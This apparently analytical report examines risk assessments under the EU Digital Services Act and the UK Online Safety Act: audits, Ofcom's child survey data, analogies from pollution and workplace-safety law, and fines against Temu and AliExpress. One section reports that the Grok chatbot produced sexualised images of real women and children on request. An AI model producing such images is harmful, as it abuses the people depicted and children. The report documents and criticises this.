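Auditors gave no opinion on some of the most important duties. Holznagel read most of the first reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found that EY's Facebook audit gave no opinion on 14 provisions, including the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk. KPMG left out six provisions in its TikTok audit. The Commission was investigating the companies at the time, and the auditors said it might have evidence they had not seen.

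The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes the large audit firms, had recommended skipping duties under investigation. Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. That fear is understandable, but Holznagel points out that the Act contains no exemption for these duties. EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. An auditor could give an opinion on the evidence it had and acknowledge that the Commission might know more, rather than skip the duties there is most reason to audit.

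Where they did give opinions, the large audit firms avoided interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation. For many duties, EY copied the words of the Act and added Meta's own definition where there was one. Meta defined "timely" complaint handling as within 72 hours, and "frequently" posting illegal content as seven violations in a year. The audits helpfully made these definitions public, but a test is fairly easy to pass when the company being audited defines its terms.

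This caution affected what EY noticed. Facebook must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and campaigners had complained that its version did not stay selected. But nobody had decided beforehand that the feed had to stay selected to count as a real choice, and Holznagel found no mention of the problem in EY's audit.

Recommender systems got the least scrutiny. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they offered no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithms. For YouTube, EY compared the code and internal documents with the public description of how ranking works. This would catch a false description, but it does not show what the feed recommends to a lonely teenager. The Commission's rules require auditors to test algorithms only if they still have "reasonable doubts" after other checks. Holznagel argues that years of research and whistleblower evidence should have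 given auditors such doubts.

Solarova and colleagues looked more closely at four audits (YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) and at three duties that depend on algorithms. Platforms must let users change how the feed ranks posts, must not show minors adverts based on profiling, and must not target adverts using sensitive data such as health or sexual orientation. The researchers recorded how each auditor checked each duty, which gave them 12 comparisons.

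The checks varied a great deal. For feed controls, EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after a user changed the settings, but for Facebook and Instagram it mainly confirmed that the controls existed and were easy to reach. The law's rule on adverts to minors applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. In the Meta audits, this meant the user's stated age, a kind of evidence that Ofcom told British firms not to rely on. EY also said it had confirmed that YouTube sorts minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no figure.

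KPMG was more candid about TikTok. It admitted that it lacked the evidence to tell whether users' choices had properly changed the feed throughout the year, because the system kept changing. Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while YouTube received positive ones without supporting figures. If this pattern held more widely, platforms with more honest auditors would get worse conclusions, but four audits by two firms are too few to tell. The researchers also saw only the public versions, so the missing tests may be in confidential annexes.

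They recommend that auditors run simulated accounts and record what the platform shows them. An auditor could register accounts as fourteen-year-olds, have them linger on diet videos and count what the platform shows them over the next several weeks. That would come much closer to answering the question about Tarn's feed than interviewing Tarn's managers again.

Albert compared all 19 first-round audits and found that most opinions on systemic risk were "positive" or "positive with comments", and that the recommendations were vague and procedural. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search wanted clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but none of them said that a particular feature should have had one.

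### How X changed its auditor

FTI Consulting, which audited X, gave an opinion on the platform's handling of systemic risk even though the Commission had opened an investigation in December 2023 that covered it. FTI was the only first-round auditor to issue negative conclusions on the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data risks but did not produce it. FTI also criticised X's analysis of a policy called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X leaves more borderline posts up but limits how widely they spread. X had counted the policy only as a mitigation, but FTI expected it to also consider whether leaving the posts up added to the risk.

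X declined to carry out these recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the next audit it hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO followed the group's advice and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

Albert argues that X chose an auditor it could expect to stay silent. The sequence of events fits this explanation but does not prove the motive. AliExpress also changed auditors between the first two rounds, without having received a negative opinion on systemic risk. Companies also don't always replace an auditor that gives them a bad audit. FTI also audits Pornhub, and Scott and Jahangir report that it found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to check every visitor's age,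 and FTI rejected its argument that doing so would send people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk.

The weakness exists whatever X intended. A company can ignore a critical auditor and replace it, and other firms can see this. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms or creating independent, state-funded auditing bodies. If the Commission assigned the auditor, a company would gain little by looking for a more lenient one. But the Commission would also have to reject the practice of skipping duties under investigation, or the new auditor might leave them unassessed too.

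### First attempts and the Board's reports

Companies and auditors have a reasonable defence, at least for the first round, because nobody had assessed a social network's effects on elections, public health and fundamental rights under a law like this before. The Act did not define an acceptable level of risk, and the Commission supplied no template. Reich and Calabrese thought the lack of a template may even have helped, because companies working separately could raise issues that a rigid form would have excluded. The Knight-Georgetown Institute called the first round an important step towards transparency, despite its complaints about the contents.

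There are also limits to what a company can safely publish. Drug sellers already use slang and emojis to get past moderators, and if Tarn published the list of terms its software looks for, sellers would switch to others. Personal data and trade secrets need protection too. But these limits don't justify leaving out every number. Tarn could publish the share of illegal videos its software misses without revealing how to get past it, and Snapchat and YouTube have shown that companies can at least measure such things.

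The excuse that the standard is undefined gets weaker each year, though regulators are partly to blame for how slowly one is emerging. The Act asks the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, to publish an annual report with the Commission on the most prominent risks and the best ways to mitigate them. The Board's first report, in November 2025, listed companies' measures without judging how well they worked. *From First to Second Iteration* criticises the report for adopting the companies' view that harm comes mainly from bad actors and that product design is largely neutral.

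The second report, from the European Board for Digital Services (2026), draws on assessments of 25 services and goes a little further. The Board lists risks to minors among the most prominent and recurrent. It accepts that business models aimed at keeping people online may lead companies to design choices that worsen risks, and that feeds built to maximise viewing time may encourage compulsive use. It also includes some risks that companies had not identified, provided several independent experts had corroborated them. The critical studies of reports and audits therefore had some effect, and the Board cites several of them.

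But the Board again declined to call any measure a "best" or even "good" practice, and it states that its report is neither guidance on how to comply nor a judgement on whether anyone has. The report therefore doesn't tell companies or their auditors how much testing is enough. The Board expects to identify best practices in future editions, as experience accumulates and researchers get access to more data.

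Watolla seems to have misread an awkward sentence in the first report when criticising it for covering only risks that had already led to harm. The Board uses much the same sentence in the second report, but first distinguishes a risk of harm from harm that has occurred, and says that the report covers only the risks. Parents therefore cannot learn from the report's list of dangers to children how many children came to harm, or whether the number rose or fell.

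## Whether harm fell

Finding out whether fewer teenagers are seeing eating disorder videos requires counting the videos or surveying teenagers. Ofcom has surveyed them, and so far their answers have barely changed. The surveys cannot show whether the law is responsible for the lack of change. There is better evidence about the effects of older laws on pollution and workplace safety, because researchers could compare similar firms that faced different requirements.

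### Ofcom's survey of children

The Children's Online Safety Tracker is a repeated survey of children aged 8 to 17. Ofcom ran the first wave in March and April 2025, before the children's duties took effect on 25 July, and the second in November and December. Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), published in May, compares the two waves.

The researchers recruited children through parents who had signed up to online survey panels. They interviewed 3,142 children in the first wave and 3,387 in the second, but asked only some of those aged 11 to 17 about harmful content. The comparison uses 1,396 of these children from the first wave and 1,625 from the second.

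Each child read a list of 18 to 20 kinds of harmful content, described in child-friendly words, and picked any they had seen or heard online in the past four weeks. The list covered the Act's primary priority content, such as pornography, and its priority content, such as bullying. Children who had seen or heard something then answered questions about one example, including where they came across it and what they did next.

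| What children aged 11 to 17 recalled | Before the duties | After the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any listed harmful content in four weeks | 70% | 73% |
| Any primary priority content | 30% | 31% |
| Bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Something inappropriate that upset or scared them or made them uncomfortable | 29% | 24% |
| Of those who saw harmful content: came across it while scrolling a feed | 37% | 35% |
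| Of those who saw harmful content: came across it in comments | 14% | 21% |

The rise from 70% to 73% could easily be chance. According to the survey's technical report, Ofcom's *Children’s Online Safety Tracker (COST) Wave 2*, a change at around this level has to exceed 3.5 percentage points to be statistically significant. The true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 6.5 points. A small improvement is therefore possible, but a large one is very unlikely unless children answered the questions differently the second time.

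The second figure is also slightly higher because Ofcom left 27 children out of the comparison. They had seen only body stigma or depression content, which the second wave added questions about. In the first wave, such children stayed in the sample and counted as having seen none of the content asked about. Counting the 27 the same way would lower the second figure to about 72%.

Children's answers to two questions about their feelings gave conflicting evidence, so citing only one would be misleading. Fewer children recalled something that had upset or scared them. Ofcom thought this might reflect a decline in the worst material, but warned that such memories are unreliable. But the share who were always or mostly happy that what they saw online suited their age also fell, from 81% to 74%.

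### What a yes-or-no answer misses

Suppose a fourteen-year-old sees forty videos a month on Tarn that encourage extreme dieting. Tarn changes its feed, and she now sees five. She has still seen this kind of content in the past four weeks, so she gives the same answer in Ofcom's survey as before. Tarn could make the same improvement for every child who uses the app without changing Ofcom's headline figure.

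Ofcom acknowledges that the survey does not distinguish a single encounter from persistent exposure, and is considering whether future waves should. The survey counts how many different kinds of harmful content each child recalls, which was nearly five in both waves, but forty diet videos count as one kind. This is a serious gap, since repetition was one of the main reasons for regulating systems instead of individual posts. Eating disorder content was also the most commonly recalled kind of primary priority content in the second wave, at 23%.

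The reported level of harm depends heavily on how the survey questions are worded. Internet Matters, a British online safety charity, found in a separate survey that 52% of children had experienced at least one harm covered by the Act in the past twelve months. Ofcom's figure is much higher even though it covers only four weeks. Because the questions differed, neither percentage is a good measure of how dangerous the internet is for children, and the change between waves of the same survey is more informative.

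### Feeds, platforms and reports

Feeds remained the most common route to harmful content. In the second wave, the feed accounted for 57% of the encounters children described on TikTok and 51% of those on Instagram. Only 1% of children who had seen harmful content said they had searched for it.

The figures rose for some platforms and fell for others. *Service Associated with Recalled Exposure to Harmful Content (11-17y)*, a chart from the Brussels think tank Lisbon Council, shows that 53% of the children who had seen harmful content named TikTok as a place where they saw it, up 9 percentage points. Snapchat's share also rose, while Facebook's fell. For primary priority content, TikTok's share rose from 35% to 42%, while YouTube's fell from 32% to 25% and Facebook's from 30% to 23%.

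Popular platforms tend to come top of such lists because more children use them, so Ofcom also calculated the share of each platform's child users who had seen harmful content there. On this measure X (61%) was about level with TikTok (60%), although only 14% of children used X.

In the second wave, only 12% of children who had seen harmful content reported the example they were asked about. Among those who reported it, the share whom the service told it would look into the report rose from 13% to 27%, while the share who said the content was removed fell from 41% to 27%. Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of Reporting Harmful Content Among 11-17-Year-Olds* calls this combination a "communication-action paradox". Ofcom's summary highlights the increase but does not mention the fall.

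Ofcom's survey does not show that removals fell, although its results look like box-ticking, with platforms improving their replies while removing less. The percentages come from only 116 children in the first wave and 119 in the second. In samples this small, a 14-point fall is only slightly more than chance would normally produce, and Ofcom compared dozens of figures, some of which will look significant by luck. Children may also not know that a platform later removed the post. The result is still a good reason to ask platforms for their own removal figures.

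### The October 2026 report

The Act requires Ofcom to publish a report on content harmful to children at least every three years. The first, Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), came out on 22 October. Ofcom had planned to include a third wave of the tracker.

Ofcom found no significant change over the first nine months in the share of children who encountered harmful content, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). It also found no new evidence that the effects on children had become more or less severe. It again identified personalised feeds as a common route to harmful content, but did not establish that they were why exposure had stayed the same. It recommended adding body stigma and depression content to the Act's list of priority content.

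Some of the coverage went further than the findings. William (2026), in *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*, reported no significant change in the number of children "suffering harm from social media". The main measure was whether children remembered encountering certain material. Many children scroll past a violent video and are fine, but the measure counts each of them the same as a child who sees many posts about self-harm and may be badly hurt. In its February *Call for evidence* (2026), Ofcom had asked how often children encounter such content as well as how many do. Frequency would probably be the better guide to harm.

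### Why the surveys cannot settle the cause

The two survey results are not enough to determine what the duties achieved, because that also depends on what children would have seen in late 2025 without them. If exposure would otherwise have risen to 80%, because of new AI tools or a change of policy at one large platform, the duties prevented 7 points of exposure. If it would otherwise have fallen to 68%, the duties increased exposure by 5 points, perhaps by moving children to less careful services.

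Researchers usually deal with this by finding a similar group that the law does not cover. The duties to protect children began on the same day across the UK, so there was no such group. Other countries are an imperfect substitute because many changed their own rules at about the same time. *New rules have failed to lower amount of harmful online content faced* (Casey, 2026) reports much the same disappointment from experts in Ireland, where the EU's law applies.

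The two waves also took place at different times of year, the first in spring and the second just before Christmas, when children may use their phones differently. Publicity about the Act may have taught some children to recognise harmful content that they would previously have ignored.

Platforms could produce better evidence, because they already test new feeds on some of their users. If Tarn broke up runs of diet videos for a random half of its teenage users for a month, it would learn far more about that mitigation than from a national survey, and Ofcom could ask for the results.

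### Four explanations for the lack of change

One explanation is that it is too early to tell. Woods told the Communications and Digital Committee in November that the delay before the codes took effect made the regime hard to assess, and that enforcement was only just beginning. This explanation is strong for the second wave, since many large firms had not written a decent risk assessment by then. It is weaker for the October report and will be weaker still next year. Ofcom's *Online Safety in 2025* (2025) called for "meaningful, measurable" improvement in 2026, so Ofcom did not expect to wait indefinitely.

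Sir Jeremy Wright's suggestion that harms are multiplying can be tested. If he is right, exposure should have risen faster in similar countries without such duties, or on services too small for most of the codes' measures to apply, but nobody has yet shown that it did.

Campaigners blame weak regulation. A report by the research agency Revealing Reality (2025) predicted in October 2025 that Ofcom's "deeply unambitious approach" would fail to match the scale of the problem. The prediction has held up so far, but it would also have held up under any of the other explanations. If weak regulation is the main problem, exposure should decline on the platforms that Ofcom pursues hardest, relative to the rest.

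The duty of care may be the wrong tool, at least for some harms, which is the most worrying possibility for its defenders. Bullying is the kind of harmful content children recall most often, and much of it comes from other children. Platforms can make bullying harder, but they probably have less control over it than over what their feeds recommend. The government's plan to ban under-16s from social media suggests that ministers have lost some confidence in making the services safe for them. This explanation would be much more convincing if platforms adopted every measure in the codes and exposure still did not fall.

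These explanations could all be true, but the first and third seem the most likely to matter. Most firms had changed little by the end of 2025, and few had a strong reason to change.

### Where something did change

Age checks have spread quickly. In a separate survey of children with social media profiles, the share who recalled being asked to prove their age rose from 41% to 51%. Many of these checks asked only for a date of birth, but the share of all the children surveyed who had faced a stricter check, such as a face scan or a passport request, rose from 10% in July 2025 to 22% in January 2026. Only 5% of those aged 13 to 17 said they had got round a check in the past year.

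The Act specifically requires "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from pornography and other primary priority content on services that allow it. Ofcom estimates that UK users visit around 20,000 pornography services. Because a website either checks ages or doesn't, Ofcom can find those that don't without reading their risk assessments. In July 2026, Ofcom described the growth in checks as "unprecedented" in its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026*, but also said that social media companies had failed to enforce their own minimum ages properly.

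This contrast suggests that the specific requirement caused most of the growth, though some of it probably had other causes. Among children asked to prove their age, the share who had encountered a face scan went from 5% to 11% to 14% over the first three rounds of the survey, then doubled to 28% in January 2026. That month Roblox, one of the services in the survey, began requiring age checks for chat worldwide, while also facing lawsuits in the United States.

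Specific measures are not always enough to reduce harm, either. Ofcom's code recommends that certain services add a child to a group chat only after the child accepts an invitation. Yet among children who had been added or invited to a group chat, the share who had joined one automatically rose from 28% to 33%. The measure does not apply to every service, but Ofcom intended the share to fall.

The share of children who recalled seeing primary priority content hardly changed as age checks spread, so more checks do not necessarily mean less harm. An age check on a pornography site does not stop children from seeing eating disorder videos on a social network, which does not need the same check if it officially bans those videos.

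### Plants that had to plan

American laws on toxic chemicals provide the comparison group that Ofcom lacks. Only fourteen states required factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. Lori Bennear, an environmental economist at Duke University, used this difference between states in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), a study of just over 31,000 manufacturing plants.

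Bennear compared the change in releases at plants in states with planning laws to the change at plants elsewhere. Suppose average releases fell from 100 tonnes to 60 in the first group and from 100 to 80 in the second. Better technology or a weak economy might explain the 20-tonne fall that both groups shared. The extra 20-tonne fall in the first group would be the estimated effect of the laws.

Bennear found that these laws reduced reported releases by around 30%, and that plants subject to them were more likely to adopt methods that create less pollution in the first place. This is a large effect for laws that mostly did not require plants to carry out their plans. The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because plants identified the cheapest improvements in their first plans and had fewer left to find.

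The study's main weakness is its data. Plants reported their own releases, and only for chemicals they used in more than a set quantity. A plant whose use fell from slightly above this limit to slightly below it would seem to have stopped releasing the chemical altogether. In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Bennear estimated that such cases might account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. States that passed planning laws may also have differed from the others in ways the study could not fully adjust for. Weight is also a crude measure of harm, since a tonne of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a tonne of another.

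Even so, a plant that halved its pollution would show an improvement in this data. Ofcom's main measure is more like recording whether a plant released any toxic chemicals at all. A planning duty on platforms could therefore have an effect as large as the one Bennear found without the tracker detecting much of it. The effect could also be much smaller, since platforms have less financial reason than factories to act on their plans.

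### Inspections at random

California provides even better evidence on enforcement. Its workplace safety regulator randomly chose some businesses in high-hazard industries for inspection, so the inspected businesses should not have been systematically better or worse than the others. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

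Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than they would have had without inspection. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

The random selection makes this more convincing than any evidence available on platforms. But both groups had to obey the same safety laws, so the 9.4% is the effect of adding an inspection and does not show how much the laws achieved on their own. The study also does not show whether the penalties, the inspector's advice or the fear of another visit produced that effect. The workplaces were also unusually dangerous, and an inspector can spot an unguarded machine more easily than a harmful ranking model.

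What inspectors check also seems to matter. Since 1991 California has required employers to have a written programme for preventing injuries. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (John Mendeloff and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2012) found that injuries did not fall noticeably when inspectors penalised a business only for lacking the document. When inspectors looked further and found that a business had failed to train workers, deal with hazards or investigate accidents, its injury rate fell by more than 20% over the next two years. Inspectors did this in only about 5% of cases.

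This comparison was not randomised, so businesses with serious failings may have had an unusually bad year and might have improved somewhat anyway. But the result agrees with the randomised study, and it is uncomfortable for Ofcom, whose reviews of risk assessments have so far relied heavily on documents.

### British deaths at work since 1974

Supporters of the duty of care often cite the fall in workplace deaths after the Health and Safety at Work Act. In Great Britain, 651 employees died in workplace accidents in 1974. The Health and Safety Executive counted 124 deaths in the year to March 2025, a fall of 81%, even though the later figure also includes the self-employed and more people now have jobs.

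The Act probably contributed to the fall in deaths, but nobody can say how much. In 1974 Britain had around a quarter of a million coal miners, and it now has almost none. Manufacturing has lost most of its jobs, and an office worker is much less likely to die in an accident than a steelworker, whatever the law requires. Machines have taken over dangerous tasks, and doctors can save people whose injuries would once have killed them. Deaths were also falling long before the Act. Accidents in coal mines alone killed more than a thousand people a year before the First World War.

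American figures make the British ones harder to interpret. The US workplace safety law of 1970 includes a general duty but relies much more on detailed standards. Deaths at work in the US fell from about 38 a day in 1970 to 15 a day in 2023, while the workforce roughly doubled. Workplace safety thus improved greatly under two rather different legal approaches, which suggests either that both worked or that much of the improvement had other causes.

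The count also leaves out deaths from diseases that develop slowly. Mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by asbestos, still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain, mostly because of exposure decades ago. A fall in accidents is weak evidence about harms like this, which build up gradually and are hard to trace to one employer. Some of the effects of social media on teenagers may be closer to this kind of harm than to an accident.

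### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All fourteen people on board died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is probably the best-known account of a risk assessment that became a paper exercise.

Fuel had most likely reached a very hot pipe in a compartment beside one of the tanks. Design changes made decades earlier had created this danger, which should have been caught in the aircraft's safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared this one for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

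Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, so they treated the work as documenting something they already knew. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear when it presented the work as finished. The Ministry's team failed to check the work properly, and QinetiQ approved it without doing the job of an independent adviser. The fire risk in the compartment was rated "tolerable".

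The safety case therefore had an expert author, a customer with strong reasons to care and an outside reviewer, which is more scrutiny than most UK platforms' risk assessments receive. It also covered a physical machine that engineers could open and inspect. These advantages helped little, because nobody was seriously trying to find out whether the aircraft was dangerous.

One disaster cannot show how often safety cases fail, because the ones that prevent fires don't lead to public inquiries. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would start by looking for danger instead of trying to prove that the aircraft was safe. He also wanted them to be shorter, with more involvement from the people who operated and maintained the aircraft.

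## What enforcement has shown

Haddon-Cave could show what was wrong with the Nimrod safety case because an aircraft had already caught fire. A regulator that wants to penalise a platform for a bad risk assessment has to prove the fault without waiting for a disaster. The European Commission has done this twice, both times against online marketplaces, where investigators could check the products on sale. Ofcom's early fines were mostly for missing age checks and unanswered requests for information.

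### Temu's first risk assessment

Temu is a Chinese-owned marketplace where sellers offer cheap goods. It entered the EU market in 2023 and had 93.7 million monthly users there by July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In May 2024 the European consumer organisation BEUC complained to the Commission that Temu did too little to make its sellers traceable, used manipulative designs and failed to explain how it recommends products. BEUC's *Commission’s findings on Temu is a first step* treats the Commission's later case as a direct result of that complaint, although the risk assessment was not among the complaint's three grounds.

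The Commission sent Temu formal questions in June and October 2024 and opened proceedings on 31 October, the same month as Temu's first risk assessment. It published preliminary findings, which set out the case a company must answer, on 28 July 2025. On 28 May 2026 it fined Temu €200 million.

The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults. Temu relied on general information about risks in online retail instead of evidence about its own marketplace. It seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. It also did not properly examine how its design, including its recommender system and influencer programme, might spread those products.

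The first fault is like Tarn writing that short-video apps can expose teenagers to diet content, without checking what its own feed shows them. The influencer programme is a less obvious risk. Temu pays online creators a commission on the sales they bring in, so a creator can profit from promoting a dangerous charger without knowing it is dangerous. In *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026), Catalina Goanta of Utrecht University says the Commission had never before treated influencer marketing as a risk factor of this kind. Other marketplaces with such programmes now know they have to assess them.

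### The test purchases

The Commission checked Temu's account of its risks by having an independent organisation buy and test products from the site. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limits or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Customs and market surveillance authorities also reported high rates of illegal products in the categories tested.

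Temu had told the Commission that customers would seldom encounter illegal products. A modest round of test shopping was enough to show that this was badly wrong for at least some common purchases. The results don't show what share of all products on Temu is illegal, because the testers concentrated on particular kinds of product and the Commission's announcement gives no exact percentages.

Temu could have done the same exercise itself at trivial cost for a company of its size, as consumer groups already had. By February 2025, BEUC had published tests that found phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm, in toys from Temu at up to 240 times the legal limit. It is therefore hard to believe that Temu could not have obtained such evidence when it wrote its assessment.

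### Temu's reply and the size of the fine

Temu disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. It said that the case concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems. The objection about first attempts is reasonable, since the Commission had supplied no template. But the Commission also relied on an interim assessment from 2025, and a company should not need a template to know that it should use data from its own marketplace when assessing it.

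The investigation took 270 days to reach preliminary findings and another 304 to reach a fine, almost 19 months in all. Temu was due to write its next annual assessment well before it officially learned what was wrong with the first.

The legal maximum is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Temu's parent, PDD Holdings, reported revenue of about $54 billion for 2024, or roughly €50 billion. If the limit applies to the whole group, the maximum on that year's revenue would have been about €3 billion, and Temu's €200 million fine was about a fifteenth of that. Officials stressed that the 6% is a ceiling and not a target, according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks* (2026). The fine comes to only about €2 for each of Temu's monthly users in the EU, which a company might regard as a tolerable cost of doing business if there were no further consequences.

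### After the fine

Temu had until 28 August 2026 to submit an action plan. *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission accepted the plan on 26 October. Temu promised to analyse the risks of its own platform, use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its mitigations work, and assess the limits of its moderation. It will also examine whether its recommender system spreads illegal goods and how sellers manipulate its features to promote them.

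Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026. It is due in late February 2027, almost 28 months after the case began. The promise to measure results comes closer to Woods and Perrin's harm reduction cycle than anything in the original assessment, but nearly all of the plan is about understanding the risks better, which does not by itself remove any chargers from the site.

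On 17 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Temu's product checks and system for penalising sellers were ineffective and that its moderation was weak (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Temu can contest these findings. They came more than two years after the Commission opened the case, and customers waited longer for it to address Temu's mitigations than its paperwork.

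A parallel case suggests that the vagueness of the duty is not to blame for the delay. In November 2024 the Commission and national authorities told Temu that it was breaking consumer protection law, which contains fairly specific bans on practices such as fake discounts. They accepted its commitments on 26 November 2026. The European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026) says that Temu will stop making people play games such as "spin the wheel" before they can shop. Temu had made many changes in the meantime, and the action covered an unusually large number of complaints, but the case still took two years under the clearer law.

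### The AliExpress decision

In July, the European Commission fined a second Chinese-owned marketplace, AliExpress, a larger sum of €550 million. *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) covers both the company's risk assessment and its mitigations. CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, gives the fullest account of the faults.

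AliExpress had not properly compared its number of moderators with their workload, and it overestimated how well its system caught illegal products. Its assessment contained only one quantitative measure of moderation, which did not show whether banned products reappeared in similar listings. In its own tests, the Commission found that the site recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them.

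AliExpress's mitigations had gaps that dishonest sellers could easily find. Sellers could put a product in the wrong category to avoid stricter checks. Some shops stayed open after AliExpress had penalised them, and some illegal products stayed online for weeks after it had detected them.

These findings are more useful to other firms than the Temu decision because they show what kind of number is missing. Suppose Tarn reports that its moderators removed 50,000 videos promoting eating disorders last year. By the reasoning in the AliExpress case, that figure is of little use in judging the risk unless Tarn also knows how many such videos its moderators missed, how many people saw the removed videos before they were taken down, and how many of those videos were reposted under a new caption.

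AliExpress had already given the Commission binding commitments on several other matters in June 2025. According to *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026), the Commission faults those commitments for lacking measurable targets and outside verification. The Commission bears some responsibility for these gaps because it accepted the commitments.

AliExpress said the fine ignored its "sound risk management framework" and its improvements, and it will reportedly appeal, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026). An appeal would delay a final answer but could help everyone else, because judges would have to decide how thorough a "diligent" assessment must be. The Commission also reduced the fine because the Act is new, so later offenders may not get the same reduction.

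### Grok and the question of assessment before launch

Grok is a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI and integrated into X, Musk's social network. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them or put them in a sexual pose. Grok did so for pictures of women and children, and the images spread on X.

Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure from a random sample of Grok's images, so it is not a minimum. The group counted sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, some of which may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. The scale was appalling even if the true figure was half as large.

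If a network that can show images to millions of people adds a tool that lets anyone alter a stranger's photograph, that change ought to be big enough to require a new risk assessment before launch under both EU and UK law.

Vergnolle found that X's first three annual risk reports under the EU Act never mention Grok as a risk. Vergnolle also concluded that the Act covers all three forms in which X users can reach Grok, because each is either part of X's service or a related system. X might argue that Grok is a separate product from a separate company. Vergnolle's conclusion seems right, at least for a chatbot that answers in public replies on X, but no regulator or court has yet ruled on it. X could still have assessed Grok in a document it kept to itself.

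In one of its reports, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but a "low risk item" once controls were in place. That rating may have been defensible for the service the report described. Platforms find many abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones. A newly generated Grok image has no match in the database, so adding Grok weakened a control that a low rating would normally depend on. An assessment before launch is supposed to catch this sort of interaction between a new feature and an existing control.

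The Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok on 26 January 2026 and was still investigating in early December. Ofcom's *Online Safety Industry Bulletin* (2026) records that Ofcom also opened an investigation into X in January, over intimate images, child abuse material and pornography that children could see. That investigation was still open as of Ofcom's October update. Ofcom said publicly early on that it could not investigate how the standalone Grok app creates images, because of the way the Act treats chatbots, so its case concerns X as a social network.

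X restricted the feature within weeks, long before either regulator could reach a finding, most likely because of public outrage and threats to block the service. The risk assessment duty did not prevent the harm and so far has not led to a penalty for it. Meanwhile, lawmakers added a specific EU ban on AI tools that undress people, which took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new provisions when it has not enforced existing ones. But a ban on a particular use is easier to enforce, and would not require anyone to settle whether Grok belonged in X's report.

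### TikTok's feed

A real case now closely resembles the example of the diet videos in Tarn's feed. On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risk of "rabbit holes", in which its For You feed shows a user one video after another about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. The harm may come from the repetition, even if each video complies with TikTok's rules.

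*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) shows that TikTok identified the problem in its 2025 risk assessment, under the name "Concentrated Content". TikTok admitted that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when the videos are allowed. It grouped this risk with long viewing sessions and dangerous challenges in a category called "Online Engagement Risks", and rated the category as a whole, at medium-high risk before mitigations and medium afterwards.

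The main mitigation is software that spaces out similar videos, but the assessment does not specify how much repetition the software allows. To support the medium rating, TikTok cited removals of videos that break its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that the software spaces out videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals cannot show whether it limits how often users see videos on the same theme.

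This failure is more interesting than Temu's because TikTok identified the risk and chose a sensible mitigation, but then measured something else. A reader who only checked that the assessment included a risk, a mitigation, a rating and some evidence would have passed it. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The company may have better evidence in its internal tests, in which case the obvious response would be to produce it.

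### Meta's scam advertisements

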